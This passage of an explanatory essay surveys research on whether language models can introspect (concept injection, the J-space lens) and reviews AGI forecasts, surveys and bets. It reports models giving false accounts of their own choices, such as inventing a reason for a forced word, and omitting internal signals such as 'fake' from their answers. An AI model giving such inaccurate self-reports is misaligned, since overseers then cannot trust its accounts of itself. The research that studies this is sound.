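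These rates make a positive report much more informative than a negative one. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections, never raises a false alarm, and receives an injection in half of 100 trials. It will correctly report ten injections and miss the other 40, so 40 of its 90 negative reports will be wrong. Someone relying on such a model to report its own faults could take its warnings seriously but could conclude little from the absence of a warning.

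Lindsey checked whether the injections made the model more likely to say yes to any question. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. But the model needed a strong hint about what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. He also warned that the models may invent the other details in their reports, such as how the injected thought feels.

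In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If he had also inserted the pattern for bread into its activations from before the answer, it was more likely to say it had intended the word and to make up a reason. So the model's reply depended partly on its earlier activations, as introspection requires, but the account it gave was false.

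Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete things. Noticing an injection and identifying it therefore seem to be separate abilities. Lindsey had seen a hint of this when he injected random patterns into Opus 4.1. It sometimes noticed them, though less often than injected concepts, and named things like a mirror or water.

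Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) also studied open models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. According to a summary by Macar, the models detected injected concepts at modest rates with no false alarms, across different wordings of the question. The ability was absent before the later stages of training and emerged when training contrasted preferred answers with rejected ones. This is surprising because ordinary training doesn't involve injected concepts. Lindsey suggests that the models may have an anomaly-detection mechanism that developed for some other purpose.

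Researchers are also trying to train models directly to introspect. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites 2026 papers that include a method for training small models to do this and a "reality check" on whether models can introspect at all. A model that succeeds after such training would need to be tested on other kinds of internal state, because it could learn to recognize injected patterns and still be unable to report anything else about itself.

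### The J-space

Injection experiments don't show which of a model's ordinary states it can report. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed an answer in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for activations that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not the model then says it.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the activations at the last layer, from which the model's next token is read. If *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> stands for the activations at layer ℓ, the lens uses the average of

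∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>

over a thousand pieces of text, at the same position and all later ones. The average matters because a change that leads to the word "spider" in only one unusual context largely washes out. Combined with the model's own rule for turning final activations into tokens, this gives one direction per token at each layer. The J-space consists of the activation patterns that researchers can build from a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most.

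Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model reported rugby. They then split the model's full representations of many concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside held 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping that part brought the new answer into the model's five most likely responses in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%.

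The lens was designed to find words the model could say, so some link with reports was expected. More surprisingly, the model also reasons with these states. When it had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed the answers to 70% of 50 two-step questions.

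Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
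| Spot a French sentence inserted in the passage | Spotted | Spotted |

So the model can write Spanish while reporting that the passage is in French. In another experiment, it continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke them in about the right places, although no character count appeared in its J-space. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and the number did appear there. The question had moved the information into the J-space, where the model could report it. The answer was correct, but it described a thought the model had only because it was asked.

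Some reports based on the J-space would still fail Lindsey's fourth requirement, because a model that names soccer may only be following an inclination to say "soccer". Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the injected-thought experiment using J-space directions, and the model named the planted concept in most trials. But they had written the start of the model's answer for it, including a claim that it had detected a thought, so the experiment tested whether the model could name the concept, not whether it would notice it.

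The lens is also limited to concepts with single-token names, and it doesn't show how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. A model's answer may omit what is in its J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 read fabricated search results, for example, the lens showed words such as "fake" that did not necessarily appear in the answer. In such cases researchers learn more from the activations than from the model's report.

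Anthropic was studying its own models, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model. His replication appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of invited responses collected by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

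### How well people introspect

People are often wrong about their own minds, especially about what caused their choices. The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers tended to choose pairs further to the right. None gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

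Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using general ideas about why people choose things, and that an observer with the same ideas would give much the same explanation. If so, people fail the test now used for language models, because their reports about causes are no better than an outsider's. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" has a human parallel in studies of choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly replaces the option a person chose and many people go on to defend a choice they never made.

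The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache accept that people have genuine introspection but say it is mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. People can usually list the steps of a long multiplication but can't explain how they recognized a face. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that language models may have a similar limit, though they caution that the evidence is still limited. They point to earlier work in which a model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it had reached the answer.

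A false explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't general. Failing to notice its own internal state without a hint might be stronger evidence, since people often notice that they are guessing or distracted without being asked. But nobody has measured how often people notice a concept planted directly in their brains, so there is no human rate to compare with Opus 4.1's 20%.

### Using interpretability tools on oneself

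To repair itself, a system needs to know the real cause of a mistake. Its own explanation may mislead it, and instruments may work better. In one family of methods, researchers take activations from a model while it reads one text and insert them into the same model while it responds to another prompt, such as a request to summarize a message. The model then puts the inserted activations into words. Lindsey doesn't count this as introspection, because the model interprets its own state without being aware of doing so.

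Other methods train a model to answer questions about activations, or to describe them well enough that software can reconstruct them from the description. Reconstruction is a useful check because a description that leaves out something important should produce a poor copy. These methods can express whole ideas, whereas the Jacobian lens gives only a list of tokens. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods require much more computation and are more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the activations.

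In all these cases, people choose which activations to examine and what to do with the result. An agent with access to its own weights could in principle do this itself. It could run a copy on the text that led to a mistake, use the lens to look for a misleading concept, remove that concept, and see whether the mistake disappears. Working on a copy would also avoid the problem Schmidhuber described, that a machine reading its own state changes some of that state.

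An outsider with the same files could do all this equally well, so it would not pass the test for introspection, but that hardly matters for repair. A doctor who suspects that she has a broken wrist gets an X-ray, even though others could read the image too. After finding the faulty concept, the agent would still have the harder job of changing the weights so that the mistake doesn't return and nothing else gets worse.

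## How forecasters have used these tests

Forecasts often mention original proof, new questions and self-directed learning, but hardly any mention an AI system that repairs its own weights. Some forecasters treat one of these abilities as a milestone and predict when AI will reach it. Others use the abilities as criteria for settling bets, or argue that AGI is decades away because AI still lacks one of them.

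### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when particular tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to try.

Two of the tasks concern original proof. One is to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. The 2016 wording required a system to do this "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself, so it also tested whether AI can find good questions. The other task, which AI Impacts added in 2023, is to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each.

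Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, combined the 2023 answers into one forecast per task. The table gives the year by which each survey put the chance at 50%:

| Milestone | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2060 | On a chart only | 2045 |
| A long-standing unsolved problem | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 |
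| A paper fit for a leading machine-learning conference | Not asked | Not asked | 2042 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The last row is a demanding version of AGI. In 2023, researchers expected machines to prove publishable theorems only two years before reaching it, and to solve a Millennium problem three years after reaching it. This order is possible, since a machine could beat people at every task and still fail at a problem that people can't solve either. The forecasts show how closely researchers associated new mathematics with general intelligence.

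The theorems of 2026 arrived roughly two decades before these dates. Mathematicians were surprised too. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), an informal survey, reported that models had improved at proof faster than most of its organizers were prepared for.

It is less clear that AI now proves publishable theorems routinely. Terence Tao, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), cites a round of First Proof in which at least one AI system produced an essentially acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts 717 named open problems in papers that made substantive use of AI. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 had only partial solutions. But a language model assigned the labels from the authors' own descriptions, and the oldest problem on the list of successes is the Ramanujan–Nagell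 theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. Neither source shows that AI can routinely choose which theorems to prove.

Researchers expected AI to write an acceptable machine-learning paper before it could prove publishable theorems. Instead, AI systems proved famous theorems in 2026, while reviewers rejected both papers by AI agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The order of these milestones is more informative than their dates, because faster progress than expected in every field should have left the order roughly unchanged. AI probably advanced faster in mathematics because a computer can check a proof.

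The dates also depend heavily on how the survey questions are framed. Respondents asked to name a year for each probability predicted machines that can do everything in 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for each year predicted them in 34 years. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the forecast was 2047 for automating every task but 2116 for automating every occupation.

Researchers' forecasts have not always been too cautious. Levermore (2023) judged that by February 2023 AI had met ten of 32 narrow milestones from the 2016 survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version of the AI Impacts paper that 15 of 18 forecasts had moved later since 2016.

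### The same proof under three milestones

Whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis fulfils a forecast depends on how much human help the forecast allows. Three groups made forecasts about a Millennium problem:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Whether the Riemann proof counts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2025: 60% by 2040 | AI solves a problem or substantially assists | Yes |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023: 50% by 2050 | AI solves a long-standing problem "without more input from humans" | Probably not, because Alpöge chose the approach |
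| Metaculus, June 2026: 50% by December 2035 | AI solves a problem independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Not so far |

In the first forecast, from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts' median answer was 60%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave a probability of 81% and another quarter gave 30%. Many of those with high forecasts cited a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the problems.

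Only 17 people had contributed to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) on the forecasting website Metaculus, and together they gave a 26.5% chance that AI would solve one before 2030. The question could stay open for years after everyone agrees that the Riemann hypothesis is true, because journals are slow and Alpöge clearly helped.

Tao proposes writing the claim as a template with blanks. A forecaster has to state which tasks an AI system will do, in which fields, at what cost, with how much supervision, how often it will succeed and how good the work will be. Two people who fill in the blanks differently may not disagree. The template also makes it harder to change the terms afterwards, as both sides in this debate have done.

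### Marcus's list and the bet with Brundage

In 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, named five tasks he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and turn arbitrary published proofs into symbolic form. He offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AGI would arrive by then, and the stake had grown to $500,000 by the time Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) wrote about it in Fortune.

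In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, partly taken from Marcus's earlier lists but without any physical ones. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

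Two of the ten tasks concern proof and discovery.

The task from the 2022 list was to turn published proofs into symbolic form, and Metaculus forecasters gave it a 90% chance of happening before 2030. The word "arbitrary" in the task made it nearly impossible to judge, so Marcus and Brundage added a test after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. To pass, a system has to formalize 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without a failure. The papers can rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or that a limited amount of extra reading would connect to those libraries.

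Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was probably harder than formalizing any one of those papers. But Anthropic chose the theorem, and one success doesn't show that a system is reliable. A system that can formalize 95% of such papers has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, and an even chance requires a success rate of nearly 97%. Marcus and Brundage also suggested limiting each task to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, which the Fermat project may have exceeded. So the task is still open, though it looks likely to be completed before the deadline.

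**Making Nobel-calibre discoveries.** The discovery must be "paradigm-shifting" and involve little or no human help. The Riemann proof is famous enough, but Alpöge helped too much. People seem to have steered some other results less, such as the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but it is doubtful that solving a problem someone else posed shifts a paradigm. The judges have broad discretion and could reasonably decide either way on a stronger example, but they would probably say no on the evidence up to December 2026.

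This second task, the discoveries, is one of three on the list of ten that demand creative work of the highest quality with little human involvement. The others are Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays. If AI does the other seven tasks, Brundage still needs one of these three to win the bet. A reader fairly commented that the three go well beyond what AGI requires, but they are useful in the bet because they keep Brundage from winning on tasks that need little originality.

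### Why one forecast moved later

AI advanced in mathematics faster than expected, but a well-known forecast for AGI moved later. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first "weakly general" AI was April 2027. By July 2026, it had moved to August 2028.

The forecast refers to a single system that can do four things:

1. Pass a text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize.
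2. Score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences where grammar alone doesn't settle it.
3. Do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test, working from images of the pages.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

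The system also has to be unified enough to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game. The criteria test only school-level mathematics, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would meet none of them. The fourth criterion tests learning, but in a game that people chose and that many websites explain.

Much of the delay is due to the passing of time. If forecasters think the event is equally likely to happen in any given month, and 11 months go by without it, they should move the median 11 months later even if they have learned nothing else. The median on Metaculus moved by 16 months, so only the other five months need another explanation. Those five months are the increase in the expected wait, from 20 months to 25.

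Those five months may have little to do with AI's abilities. Somebody has to build the system, run all four tests and announce the result, and companies have little commercial reason to enter a chatbot in a contest to pass as human. A forecaster could therefore be impressed by the new theorems and still expect a longer wait for the announcement.

Short-term results also reveal little about whose view of AGI is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research and found the median forecast mostly accurate. People who expected AGI soon did about as well as people who expected it much later. Both groups expected similar progress over the next year, despite disagreeing about what would follow from it.

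### When a milestone falls without the ability

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year in five areas, giving each easier task an 80% chance and each harder one a 20% chance. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Two of the harder tasks had very different results:

- AI would write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. Cotra judged this "beaten in spirit", because the mathematics was good enough, but readers doubted that AI agents could explain it well enough to write the paper themselves.
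- AI would organize a typical wedding for 100 guests. This was clearly far from happening, and Cotra thought agents would struggle with the reliability and judgement it needs.

She had considered both equally unlikely. Most people would find planning the wedding much easier than writing the paper, so a person who could write the paper could usually be trusted to book a caterer, but that inference fails for current AI.

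Cotra's results for games were also mixed. Claude finished two Pokémon games, one of them in about 50 hours, which beat her easier forecast. But in *Slay the Spire 2*, agents with software written specially for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Cotra had asked whether AI could match a top player with 50 hours of practice, without such software. She cares about games mainly because they show how much a system improves as it plays, which is much closer to self-directed learning than proving a theorem is.

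Cotra points out a bias in nearly all such forecasts. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are easier for AI. Developers can often train AI on a precisely described task and have a computer mark the results. Forecasters need precise descriptions to avoid arguments about who was right, so AI will tend to reach their milestones sooner than it gains the vaguer abilities the milestones were meant to represent.

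*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that the main purpose of mathematics is to find significant truths and see how they are connected, and that people who expect machines to replace mathematicians wrongly assume it is to prove theorems. Proof was a good sign of understanding, a vaguer ability, as long as only people produced proofs. Now that AI can produce them too, forecasters need milestones that test the rest of the work, such as choosing a problem that other mathematicians find worth pursuing.

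A milestone arriving early also doesn't mean that AGI will arrive early by the same number of years. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected publishable theorems in 2045 and machines that could do everything in 2047. If we count the theorem milestone as met in 2026, it came 19 years early, and the same shift would put AGI in 2028. But they expected the Millennium problem milestone in 2050, so counting that as met in 2026 would make it 24 years early and put AGI in 2023, the year of the survey. Cotra thought tasks in her five areas were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she did not respond by raising her probabilities for more extreme outcomes by a fixed amount.

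### Missing abilities and long timelines

Sceptics usually argue that a general system must learn from a few examples, work reliably and handle unfamiliar problems, and that bigger versions of today's models won't do this. If they are right, AGI needs a new idea. Nobody can say when someone will have it, and turning it into a working system would take years more.

An AI system proving a theorem is weak evidence against this argument, because a system can be excellent at mathematics and still need thousands of examples to learn an office job. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about whether gains in reasoning will carry over to fields beyond mathematics and programming.

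In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, expected this by 2028. They expected AGI in 2050 and 2047 respectively, if it arrives this century. The institute's definition of AGI is strict, since AI must outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, the gap of about twenty years suggests that both groups think long software tasks leave out much of what general intelligence needs.

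These forecasters may expect progress to be slower than it will be. The same panel's median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from results soon after the survey that this was a substantial underestimate. But programming is another field where a computer can mark the answers, so the error is weaker evidence about how soon AI will learn on the job.

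The argument that AGI needs new ideas also doesn't show that it must be far away. OpenAI published the first GPT model in 2018, when few people expected much from the approach, and by 2025 its successors could solve olympiad problems. Sceptics can reply that those seven years began after someone had the idea, and still didn't produce AGI. Both points are right, but they only justify great uncertainty about the date.

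People who expect AGI soon often give a different answer, that AI will do the research that supplies whatever is missing. On this view, current models need only be good enough at research to help discover how to build models that can learn continually, even if they can't do so themselves. Suppose this discovery would take human researchers 20 years at the present pace. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, it will take about 12 years, and if AI makes it three times as fast, less than seven. If each improvement also speeds up the next, it could take even less time.

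The size of the speed-up is therefore a major point of disagreement. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, asked eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI matched top human researchers at various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. This question separates doing well at research tasks from speeding up research.

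The argument may be circular. If good research requires learning from months of failed experiments, which AI can't yet do, then AI would need this ability before it could discover how to gain it. Agents that gave up too early, as those in Kirgis and colleagues' study did, would stall such a project. But people can supply some of the judgement while AI does the rest of the work, so this problem could slow automated research without stopping it.

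A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggested a milestone that would test the argument more directly than proving a theorem would. An AI system would have to propose a new idea for the next method of training models after their initial training, and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion weights. The researcher expected such milestones to take longer because feedback on these ideas comes much more slowly.
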